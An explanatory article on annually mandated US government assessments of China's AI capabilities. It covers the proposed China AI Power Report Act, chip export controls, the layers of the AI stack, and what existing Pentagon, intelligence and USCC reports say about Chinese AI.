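# Annual government assessments of a rival state's advanced AI capabilities

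## What these assessments are

An annual government assessment of a rival state's AI capabilities is a report, required by law, that estimates how advanced another country is in artificial intelligence. It covers the rival's chips and the machines that make them, its computing capacity, its AI models, its AI funding, and its uses of AI, including military ones. The clearest case is the report on China proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), which would require the Secretary of Commerce to deliver one every year for several years, much as the Pentagon already reports each year on China's armed forces.

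A legal duty of this sort is called a reporting mandate. *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, counts 3,359 of them in the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress alone. They fall roughly into four groups: notices of a decision, descriptions of what an agency has done, plans, and studies of a problem. The first three mostly concern the government's own conduct. An assessment of a foreign country is a study, and Congress commonly orders studies only once. When it orders the same study every year, readers can compare each year's figures with the previous year's.

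Intelligence agencies also estimate what rivals can do, mainly for officials with security clearances. A secret estimate may rest on better sources, such as intercepted messages, but legislators cannot quote it in open debate and outside experts cannot check it. A mandated assessment usually has an unclassified main text, with secret information in a classified annex.

One-off studies are easier to find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, published the staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) on how China's freely downloadable AI models and its factories strengthen each other. Private researchers do similar work. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, for example, examines AI competition layer by layer. Such studies can cover one question in more depth than a yearly report can, but nobody has to repeat them, and their authors choose the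 question.

A think-tank index combines many indicators, such as papers, patents and investment, into a score or rank, using weights the think tank chose. The result suits a headline but is hard to base legislation on, because a country that drops two places may have lost ground in chips or merely published fewer papers.

The same commission's yearly report, which Congress requires, comes closer to such an assessment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". But the report also has chapters on India, Latin America and undersea competition. The commission also belongs to the legislative branch, while the executive branch holds export licence files and most intelligence.

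### From equipment to applications

The House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, describes AI as a stack in which each layer depends on the one beneath it. A report measuring a rival's AI capabilities can usefully divide the stack into five layers: chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres, trained models and applications.

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin slice of silicon. Inside a fabrication plant, some machines lay down very thin films of material, others print circuit patterns with light (lithography), and others etch material away. These machines are expensive, and few companies make them. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), one Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the most advanced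 chips require. Because there are so few sellers, the House Select Committee on the CCP could use sales records to total a year of Chinese spending with the major foreign toolmakers. It is much harder to establish where a machine goes after delivery, because US officials need Chinese permission to visit, may wait months for it, and are escorted during the visit.

An AI chip is a processor designed or optimised to train or run large AI models. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which performs many calculations at once. Beside it sits high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory without which the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Analysts can approach a year's output through a simple product:

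working chips = wafers processed × chips per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It matters a lot for AI chips because they are large. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that a standard wafer holds fewer than 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with thousands of small microchips, so each defect ruins a larger share of the output.

Companies then install the chips by the thousand in data centres. These buildings are large and use a lot of electricity, so analysts can look for them even when the owner publishes nothing. Analysts want to estimate compute, meaning processing work or capacity, which they express either in arithmetic operations or as an equivalent number of some reference chip. Counting chips isn't enough, since one model may do several times the work of another. US export rules account for this with a measure called total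 processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles in each operation. Adding this up for every chip in a building gives one figure for the whole site.

Developers use compute to train a model, running large amounts of data through a program and adjusting millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Most of those numbers are the model weights, which set how strongly each input influences the result. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a foreign agency can download them and test the model on its own machines. With a closed model, the agency can only send questions through the developer's website or software interface. The usual tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review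 Commission warns that benchmarks can overstate a model's performance, especially when they are narrow or easy to game, and that no single global standard for them exists.

Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots, surveillance systems and robots. Analysts can measure their use by counting users, downloads or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and produce, and by which companies often charge). Companies hold much of this data themselves, so outside analysts depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

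An assessment has to measure each link in the chain separately, because a count at one link doesn't settle the next. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese developers short of chips had turned to smaller models that need less compute, and that these models had also benefited from capabilities extracted from American ones. A country can also import what it cannot make, or rent chips abroad. Later links can affect earlier ones too. In *Two Loops*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and robots, whose data may improve later models. A fixed list of measurements can also become outdated. Rhodium Group criticises what it calls "AI stack myopia", a fixation on the factors behind America's lead today.

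### Export controls and the links they target

Much of the American interest in these numbers comes from export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or services abroad or require a licence to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces the current US system to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It keeps the list of controlled items and sets licence requirements according to the reason for control and the destination.

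How BIS reviews applications can matter as much as the list. An exporter facing a "presumption of denial" may apply but should expect a refusal, whereas case-by-case review offers a real chance of approval. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people whose purchases need a licence. The Entity List covers only the parts of a firm that it names, and unlisted firms can buy on others' behalf, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out.

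Most controls apply to the lower links of the chain, covering chipmaking and packaging equipment, advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. The Congressional Research Service records that BIS told suppliers of design software in 2025 that they needed a licence to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.

Export controls largely did not cover rented computing until 19 November 2026. Earlier that year, the House Select Committee on the CCP described restrictions on reaching advanced chips through the cloud as non-existent. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the new rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs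 a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips in question. The rule also removed a control on model weights that BIS had issued in January 2025 and had said four months later it would not enforce.

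The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the unclassified part of the report to state how many AI chips China's leading producers made last year. A member of Congress could compare that figure with the previous year's or with American output, but a more useful comparison would be with the number of American chips that BIS has licensed for sale to Chinese buyers. If the licensed chips provide more compute than the domestic ones, American licensing decisions affect China's supply more than Chinese fabs do, and refusing licences would reduce that supply substantially. If domestic output is far larger, American firms would still lose sales from a refusal, but it would have less effect in China.

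Some proposed laws would depend directly on the figure for China's chip output. The SCALE Act, which the House Select Committee on the CCP supports, would set export limits according to China's production capacity and would be very difficult to administer without an output figure. Another bill, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, would generally bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by joint resolution, so members would vote on the sales themselves. However, the figure mixes strong chips with weak ones unless it is accompanied by performance data, and it leaves out chips that China smuggles in or rents.

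### Who writes the report and who receives it

The Commerce Department is well placed to write these assessments because its Bureau of Industry and Security handles export licence applications, which show who wants to buy what. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The State Department deals with allied governments, some of whose companies make equipment that China wants. The Defense Department can judge what AI would add to a rival's forces. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and can draw on secret sources.

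The U.S. House bill has the Commerce Department write the report in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, the Director, and the White House science office. It does not name CAISI. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) assigns the report to "the Secretaries".

The House bill names the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee export controls in their chambers, as recipients. The Armed Services committees, which write the yearly defence bill, and the Intelligence committees, which oversee the spy agencies, also have an interest in the assessments. Drafters have to consider which committees to name because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a report addressed to Congress as a whole generally goes to one relevant committee in each chamber and may never reach the others that could use it.

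### How a mandate becomes law

Congress can mandate a report through a standalone bill. A member introduces the bill, the chamber refers it to a committee, both chambers must pass the same text, and the President signs it. Most bills stall in committee, and one that only requires a report is a low priority for floor time.

The more promising route is a larger bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, especially the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law. The Congressional Research Service found more than half of all the mandates it counted in two NDAAs and two spending laws. For the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its bill on 16 June 2026, the House passed its own on 22 July, and the committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The NDAA also includes a good deal of legislation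 on other subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, among them a State Department act, an intelligence act, a water resources act and one on forests. James Moylan of Guam, who introduced the China AI bill in the House, also tried to use a larger bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would add the same yearly report requirement to one.

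Congress can also put a request in a committee report, the explanatory document that accompanies a bill. This is easier, but the request is not legally binding unless the statute incorporates it (Marchsteiner, 2021, *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*). Agencies often have reason to comply anyway, since they want to stay on good terms with the committees that oversee them.

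The public may not see an assessment even when the law requires the government to produce it. The government may release an unclassified report, but agencies often have no duty to publish it unless the law says so. The Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* describes how the clerks log each submission and pass it to the relevant committees, which file it by their own procedures. Congress has no single repository for these reports, and copies can be hard to get.

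## Why legislatures ask for them

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, but Congress has delegated much of its authority over exports to the executive branch, which is better able to make many detailed and urgent decisions. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949. These laws set aims and procedures but left decisions about individual sales to officials.

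That arrangement lets policy change quickly and without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits. A few months later it said it would allow the sales, and in December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

Members of Congress who want to judge export-control decisions depend on the executive for the facts. The U.S. Code exempts licence applications and decisions from public disclosure. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. Chipmakers had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative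 Authority* (2026).

Intelligence can be even harder to get. In the same month, senators asked the Commerce and State Departments and the White House for a briefing on a suspected Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Nvidia's chief executive. Their letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), cited newspaper reports that senior policymakers had known of the intelligence. Mike Turner, a Republican member of the House, complained in December that the administration was not sharing information and that members could not debate the issues even in classified settings, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Turner also blamed the House's top-down leadership, which a Commerce Department report would not change.

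Even complete licence files would not include China's own chip output, which members need to know to judge whether 879,000 chips is a lot. Khawam estimates that nearly 900,000 H200-class chips is about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

### The sponsors' case

The House bill begins with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. In it, the sponsors argue that export controls must be "dynamic and adaptive" because the technology changes, China advances and buyers find new ways round the rules. They add that Congress must be "fully and currently informed" of China's current and projected AI capabilities because it may have to update the law behind the controls.

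The House and Senate versions of this bill both ask for a forecast of the coming year's chip production as well as a count of the previous year's. The forecast makes sense because legislation is slow. The Senate version appeared almost nine months after the House version.

The Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced the Senate bill in August 2026 with three other bills on export controls. The bill has no "sense of Congress" section, but Husted said the package would improve American understanding of what China is doing, strengthen enforcement and protect companies from espionage, the news agency IANS reported.

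In *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, argues that policymakers now have to make important decisions about export controls "without adequate information". It expects a yearly report to give Congress and the executive a shared understanding of China's AI capabilities. FDD Action does not review the reports Congress already receives, so it does not show how large the information gap is.

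### Four purposes

Congress uses reporting requirements to inform its study of issues, its oversight and its lawmaking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024). Supporters of a yearly report on China's AI hope it will keep the law up to date, check the executive, give everyone in the debate the same facts, and send a message abroad, though a report that does one of these things well may do another badly.

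Export laws need updating because their limits are often numbers, such as a maximum chip speed, that become outdated. For example, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales, would ban sales to China of chips above a certain performance and freeze its thresholds for at least two years after the administration submitted a required AI strategy. Khawam warns that a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it, since Congress has to act to remove it. Yearly measurements of Chinese chips would show members when a threshold had begun to block products that China could already make in quantity. Legislators could use these measurements even if the results were secret.

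Legislatures need information to oversee the executive, and officials may prefer not to volunteer it. The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which became law in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to send two committees a yearly list of licence applications for sales to certain foreign firms. The list must give the item, the buyer, the estimated value and the decision. Commerce must also report its end-use checks, which are inspections of whether buyers are following the rules. Congress passed the act amid concern that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security was approving too many sales of advanced technology to China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The first report was due in August 2026.

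The 2025 law covers only firms that are located in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and also appear on either the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. It does not cover companies that appear only on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The public may see the overall statistics but not the individual applications. The law also does not require information about what China can make for itself, which the proposed AI report would add.

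The AI report has a weakness as a check, though. Both versions of the bill call for an assessment of how well US export controls work, and Commerce, which runs the controls, would be evaluating its own performance. The Senate bill makes the State Department a co-author, but State belongs to the same administration.

The case for a public baseline comes mainly from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"* (2025), Heritage policy adviser Yuichiro Kakutani argues that the two sides in the export-control debate are working from different facts. Some former officials estimate that China has smuggled in 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, while think-tank estimates run from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Kakutani also cites an estimate that nearly 3 million chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached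 Huawei in violation of US controls, but these are separate from the smuggled Nvidia chips. Some of the disagreement would shrink if everyone stated clearly what they were counting.

Kakutani wants Congress to direct the Defense and Commerce Departments to publish a "China Tech Power" report every year, in consultation with the intelligence agencies. It would be modeled on the Pentagon's report on China's military, which gives people in Washington a common starting point for arguments about the military balance. The new report would use open sources and declassified intelligence, because many key decision-makers work in private companies and cannot see secret material. It would cover more than the China AI bills do, including quantum technology and biotechnology. It would also estimate how many chips China stockpiled before export controls began, and the mix of Chinese and Western chips in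 the servers of companies such as DeepSeek. Kakutani cites a Commerce official's 2025 figure for Huawei's chip output as the sort of information the government should update every year.

People who agree on the figures could still disagree about policy. If everyone accepted that Chinese factories make few AI chips, supporters of strict controls would conclude that American chips would add a lot to China's capacity and that the US should refuse to sell them. David Sacks, the White House AI czar when the policy changed, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to encourage China to build its own. He could accept the same low figure and treat it as a reason to sell before Huawei catches up. An agreed baseline would still help by exposing claims that depend on a wrong number.

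The message abroad is harder to evaluate. FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) describes the reporting bill as a sign that Congress intends to treat AI as a critical area of geopolitical competition. Passing the bill would send most of that message before the first report was written. The reports themselves might have more effect on allies. Japanese and Dutch companies make much of the chipmaking equipment that China wants, and their governments could defend restrictions more easily at home if they had published figures to quote. Neither version of the bill lists this as an aim.

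China would also read the report, and could learn from it what American analysts know and what they have missed. The Senate bill therefore requires the figures to be made public only to the extent that this protects intelligence sources and methods. The House bill has no such exception. A cautious agency could use the Senate's wording to withhold a figure that Kakutani would want made public.

### Objections and replies

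Congress may not need another report, because it can already hold hearings, request briefings and read what agencies send. The Export Control Reform Act also requires Commerce to provide licensing information when the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee requests it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used that power in July 2026 to demand documents about a suspected loophole, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Committees can also conduct their own investigations, and in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex.

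But these methods work best when somebody already knows what to ask. The power that Warren used covers information that Commerce has "obtained", and it would not clearly require the department to produce an estimate it had never made. Hearings depend on what the witnesses know. At a June 2025 hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres asked whether the government had designed its 2022 chip controls properly. He had heard that chips still available to China had more memory bandwidth than the best American ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied that Commerce needed more technical staff, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*. That reply did not answer the question about bandwidth.

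A yearly report is a form of regular inspection, which political scientists call "police patrol" oversight. They contrast it with "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for somebody to complain. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request the information covered by the 2025 licensing law, but BIS now has to send it every year without a request. The Senate's AI bill adds a briefing within 90 days of each report, so members could question the people who wrote it. Even legally required reports may not arrive, and in July 2026 Warren was still asking Commerce for an annual report for 2024.

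The staff time the report would take is a more serious problem. In a July 2026 letter to Commerce, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. She also noted that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration and attributes the delays partly to how its officials manage the bureau. Still, the people who understand Chinese chips well enough to write the report are probably among those BIS most needs for licensing.

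The Senate bill would reduce the burden by directing the departments to use existing assessments and intelligence where they can. Both versions allow consultation with national laboratories, companies and universities. Another bill in Husted and Warner's package would let BIS appoint up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for up to five years each. But if Congress passed the reporting bill without the hiring bill, the same staff would have more to do. With sixteen subjects to assess each year, the objection holds unless Congress adds staff or shortens the list.

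Legislators can also request a report in place of making a decision, and those who want to look active on China without a political fight have a reason to do so. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the China AI report by 47 votes to none. It approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the White House opposed, by 42 to 2, with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported. Measures that restrict sales attract powerful opponents. The Senate passed an earlier bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

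In this case, though, the committee approved both bills on the same day, and FDD Action lobbied for both. The report would also make the tougher bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, easier to use. That bill would normally give Congress 30 days to block a proposed sale of H200-class chips. Khawam warns that this might force members to let sales through without proper scrutiny or block them on incomplete information. If members already had a recent assessment of China's own chip supply, they could spend the 30 days examining the particular buyer and shipment.

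It is less certain whether Congress would use the report, and the evidence on how it uses reports in general is thin and old. *Analysis of Requirements for Recurring Reports to the Congress* (1980), published by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 2,039 reporting requirements on file. In a later review, GAO found that nobody was monitoring or evaluating how Congress used the reports it received.

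The record on arms sales is more encouraging. Since 1976 the executive has had to notify Congress of major sales, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block them without stopping one. But Khawam argues that the important stage comes before the formal notice, when the State Department consults committees privately and generally holds back a sale if a senior member objects. Information can therefore influence a decision even when Congress never votes, especially if members have a political reason to press the point. When Republicans began in late 2026 to question the administration about Nvidia's sales to China, Representative Don Bacon attributed the change partly to the party's heavy election losses, ChinaTechNews reported.

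Finally, a list of threats can bias the assessment. Both versions of the AI bill require analysts to look for stolen intellectual property, propaganda in Chinese models and security flaws that China could exploit. The bills also require recommendations to "strengthen" export controls, but not an account of what the controls cost American companies in lost sales. An analyst who thought a control did more harm than good could explain why in the section on effectiveness, but the bills do not call for recommendations to drop controls.

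The bills also call for information on Chinese weaknesses, including reliance on foreign parts, gaps in chip-design software and the effects of censorship on AI models. They require comparisons with American and allied figures where applicable, so readers could not easily treat a large Chinese figure alone as cause for alarm. Drafters could remove much of the remaining bias by asking which controls to loosen as well as which to tighten.

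## What existing official reports already say about a rival's AI

Congress already receives three yearly reports that discuss China's AI. The Pentagon writes one on China's military, the intelligence agencies write one on threats worldwide, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes one on the security effects of trade with China. The reports contain useful findings, especially on chips, but each has a broader subject than AI, and its writers have a lot of freedom over how much to say about AI each year.

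### The Pentagon's report on China's military

Congress first ordered the Defense Department's report on China's military in the defence law for fiscal year 2000. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, must produce classified and unclassified versions. It released the unclassified version of *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* on 23 December 2025.

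The most detailed AI findings are about chips. The department judged that a shortage of high-performance AI chips was still holding back China's AI industry in 2024, and that China was trying to get around it in at least five ways. Developers were getting more work out of weaker chips. Companies were stockpiling chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and its parent company High-Flyer had built up about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series processors, and Huawei had stored about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. Some firms were buying through shell companies. Huawei obtained about two million logic dies for its Ascend 910B chip this way from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. China was also investing in its own factories, and its government institutions were trying to recruit staff and obtain designs from leading chip companies, sometimes illegally.

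These numbers are hard to use without more detail. The Hopper series includes both the H100 and the much slower H20, so 50,000 Hoppers could provide very different amounts of compute. A logic die is the silicon that does the calculations, and Huawei must package it with memory to make a working AI chip. Two million dies would probably make fewer than two million chips, since some fail and a later Huawei model, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies. The figure is well below the estimate of nearly 3 million TSMC-made chips that Kakutani cites. The department does not explain how it reached its number, so readers cannot tell whether the two estimates cover different periods, measure different things or conflict over the same quantity.

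The funding figure has a similar problem. China put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024, but the fund supports the whole semiconductor industry, and the department does not estimate how much goes to AI chips.

The department concludes that Chinese developers' models came closer to those of the leading American developers in 2024. It does not say by how much or name a test that shows this, although CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models could supply such a measure. It also describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gets access to civilian AI through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. Readers can use that list to decide where to look for military use of commercial models, but not to judge how much there is.

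The department is more sceptical about Chinese weapons. Exhibitors at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow advertised drones and aircraft with AI features, which the department judged to be either hopes for the future or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". China's unmanned systems in development generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had put AI to more practical use, studying networks, tricking people into giving them access and refining their commands. The department's judgement is a useful check on the exhibitors' claims, but an airshow is limited evidence because exhibitors exaggerate some products and armed forces keep others secret.

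The department's coverage of AI looks less detailed than its coverage of military aircraft. Taiwan detected 972 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone in 2021, 1,733 in 2022, 1,703 in 2023 and about 2,771 by late November 2024. These figures show a member of Congress when the pressure rose and by how much. The department also estimates China's true defence spending in 2024 at $304–377 billion, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion, so readers can see how uncertain the estimate is. The AI passages give no similar series or range for chip production or computing capacity. This is partly because aircraft are easier to count, since they show up on radar and Taiwan publishes its sightings. But even a wide range for chip output would be more useful than the statement that China faces a shortage.

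The evidence was also about a year old when the report came out. The five workarounds do not include renting chips abroad or distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities). Both had become important issues in Washington by November 2026.

Readers may need several editions to follow a subject. The China scholar Andrew Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the report's 25th edition concentrates on new developments instead of repeating earlier analysis. The previous edition gave one reason for the PLA's interest in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda,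 and AI offered a way around this shortage. Leaving out old background shortens the report but makes it harder to compare years.

FDD (2025), the think tank affiliated with FDD Action, criticised the department for describing the Chinese military's reliance on American AI chips without mentioning President Trump's decision that month to let Nvidia sell more of them to China. The department's report focuses on 2024, which partly explains the omission, though it includes several events from 2025. American trade policy is also outside the report's main subject. A department is also unlikely to use a public report to question a decision the president has just made.

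Congress Docket's *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China* summarises a bill that would have the Pentagon do more of this work itself. The Secretary of Defense would report to the Armed Services committees on China's manufacturing of both advanced and older types of chip by 1 May 2026, and then every year for five years. This would address the biggest gap in the Pentagon's AI findings, but another report would still have to cover models, data centres and rented compute.

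### The intelligence agencies' threat assessment

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress a yearly assessment of worldwide threats. The director's office, ODNI, compiles it on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is meant for the President, policymakers, members of the armed forces and the public.

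Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the annual assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026. The heads of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency also attended (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*), so senators could question the people responsible for the assessment.

AI is a major theme of the 2026 assessment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", note its use in combat and identify China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural change in how the government describes technological rivalry and says it now treats AI, quantum computing and advanced chips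 as the main components of national power.

The change may be partly one of emphasis. BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* reports that the agencies had already concluded in their 2025 assessment that Beijing wanted to replace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. That conclusion is about China's aims and the 2026 one is about its rank, so neither gives Congress an estimate of how close the race is. China would be the most capable competitor whether its best models were three months or three years behind.

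Defense One also notes that the 2026 assessment's discussion of AI omits disinformation. Only three months earlier, the Pentagon had described an online network linked to China's Ministry of Public Security that used AI-generated content to influence opinion in Europe, Japan and the Philippines. When a report's writers choose its topics, a missing topic may mean that the problem has shrunk, that the evidence is too sensitive to publish, or that somebody preferred not to discuss it. A law that lists the required topics makes an omission easier to notice and question.

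### The commission's annual report

The law that created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) requires it to report every year on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. The commission also recommends legislation. Congressional leaders from both parties choose its twelve members, and it submits the report to the leaders of both chambers. In the opening letter of USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the members describe a "broad and bipartisan consensus" on its contents. As part of the legislative branch, the commission can criticise an administration's policy more freely than the Pentagon can.

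Its 2026 edition, released on 18 November, explains more fully than the other two reports why China is short of compute. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail those from the American firms Nvidia and AMD, and China is also behind in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software. The commission calls the resulting gap in compute "substantial" and attributes it largely to US export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*.

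The explanation is plausible, since the controls cover chips, memory and tools. But the software problem has a different cause. Many AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Chinese chipmakers would have had to persuade them to switch even if the United States had never restricted exports. To work out how much of the gap the controls caused, analysts would need to estimate what China would have bought and built without them. The word "substantial" also gives next year's readers little to compare with, since it could describe China having half of America's compute or a tenth of it.

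The commission found that Chinese firms had used data centres in places such as Malaysia to reach Nvidia chips remotely. This complicates any count of China's capacity, because the chips are outside China and their owners may not be Chinese. An analyst who relied on the Pentagon's list of workarounds would miss them.

The commission also concluded that China's military was seeking Nvidia's advanced chips. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, links this to the PLA's goal of "intelligentised warfare", meaning the use of AI in weapons, command and logistics. In Taiwan, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reported that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-related units repeatedly seeking chips such as the A100, H100 and H200 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Procurement notices prove that the units wanted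 the chips, but not that they received them. The evidence is stronger for Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions and reportedly obtained H200 chips and rented computing power.

Some of the most concrete numbers in the news coverage came from outside the commission. AsiaOne reported that Reuters had found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. According to Stan, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them. These figures should not be added or compared directly, because the first is the value of whole projects and the second is chip sales. An annual government report that collected such figures, converted them into compute and removed double counting would give Congress information it now lacks.

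The commission's 2026 report also makes 30 policy recommendations, two more than the year before, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). One would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to show that the sale would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Another would require independent security reviews and time-limited approval before anyone used Chinese open-weight models for certain sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure.

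Recommendations help legislators turn findings into bills, but they also affect how others see the findings. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 that itself calls the commission hawkish, quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology. He says Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak to it frankly. In July 2026, the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained that it could not arrange many of the meetings it wanted. The commission therefore has fewer chances to check its conclusions with the companies it writes about. A Commerce Department report that had to recommend ways to strengthen export controls would probably meet the same reluctance.

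The commission also changes its subjects from year to year. According to Radio Free Asia, its 2025 report had special studies of manufacturing innovation, energy and space. The 2026 report covered subjects such as data and the AI stack. The title of the 2026 AI chapter ends with "Part One", so a second part is presumably coming, but it may well cover new subjects instead of measuring the same things again.

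Between annual reports, the commission also publishes papers on particular questions. One of these, *Two Loops*, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives, or modified versions, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Analysts could easily repeat this count every year, but it measures developers' interest better than actual use, since a derivative may have millions of users or none. Actual use is harder to establish, even in the United States, where the House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already widespread in the economy but that much of their use was hard to track.

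In August 2026 the commission argued that American AI companies had largely exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and the physical world that web crawlers cannot reach. Data from factories and industrial robots could give China an advantage in software for robots, including military ones. This is a reason to include data in an assessment of AI capabilities, even though nobody has a good unit for measuring it. A terabyte of factory records may be very valuable for training a robot or almost worthless.

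### What other governments publish

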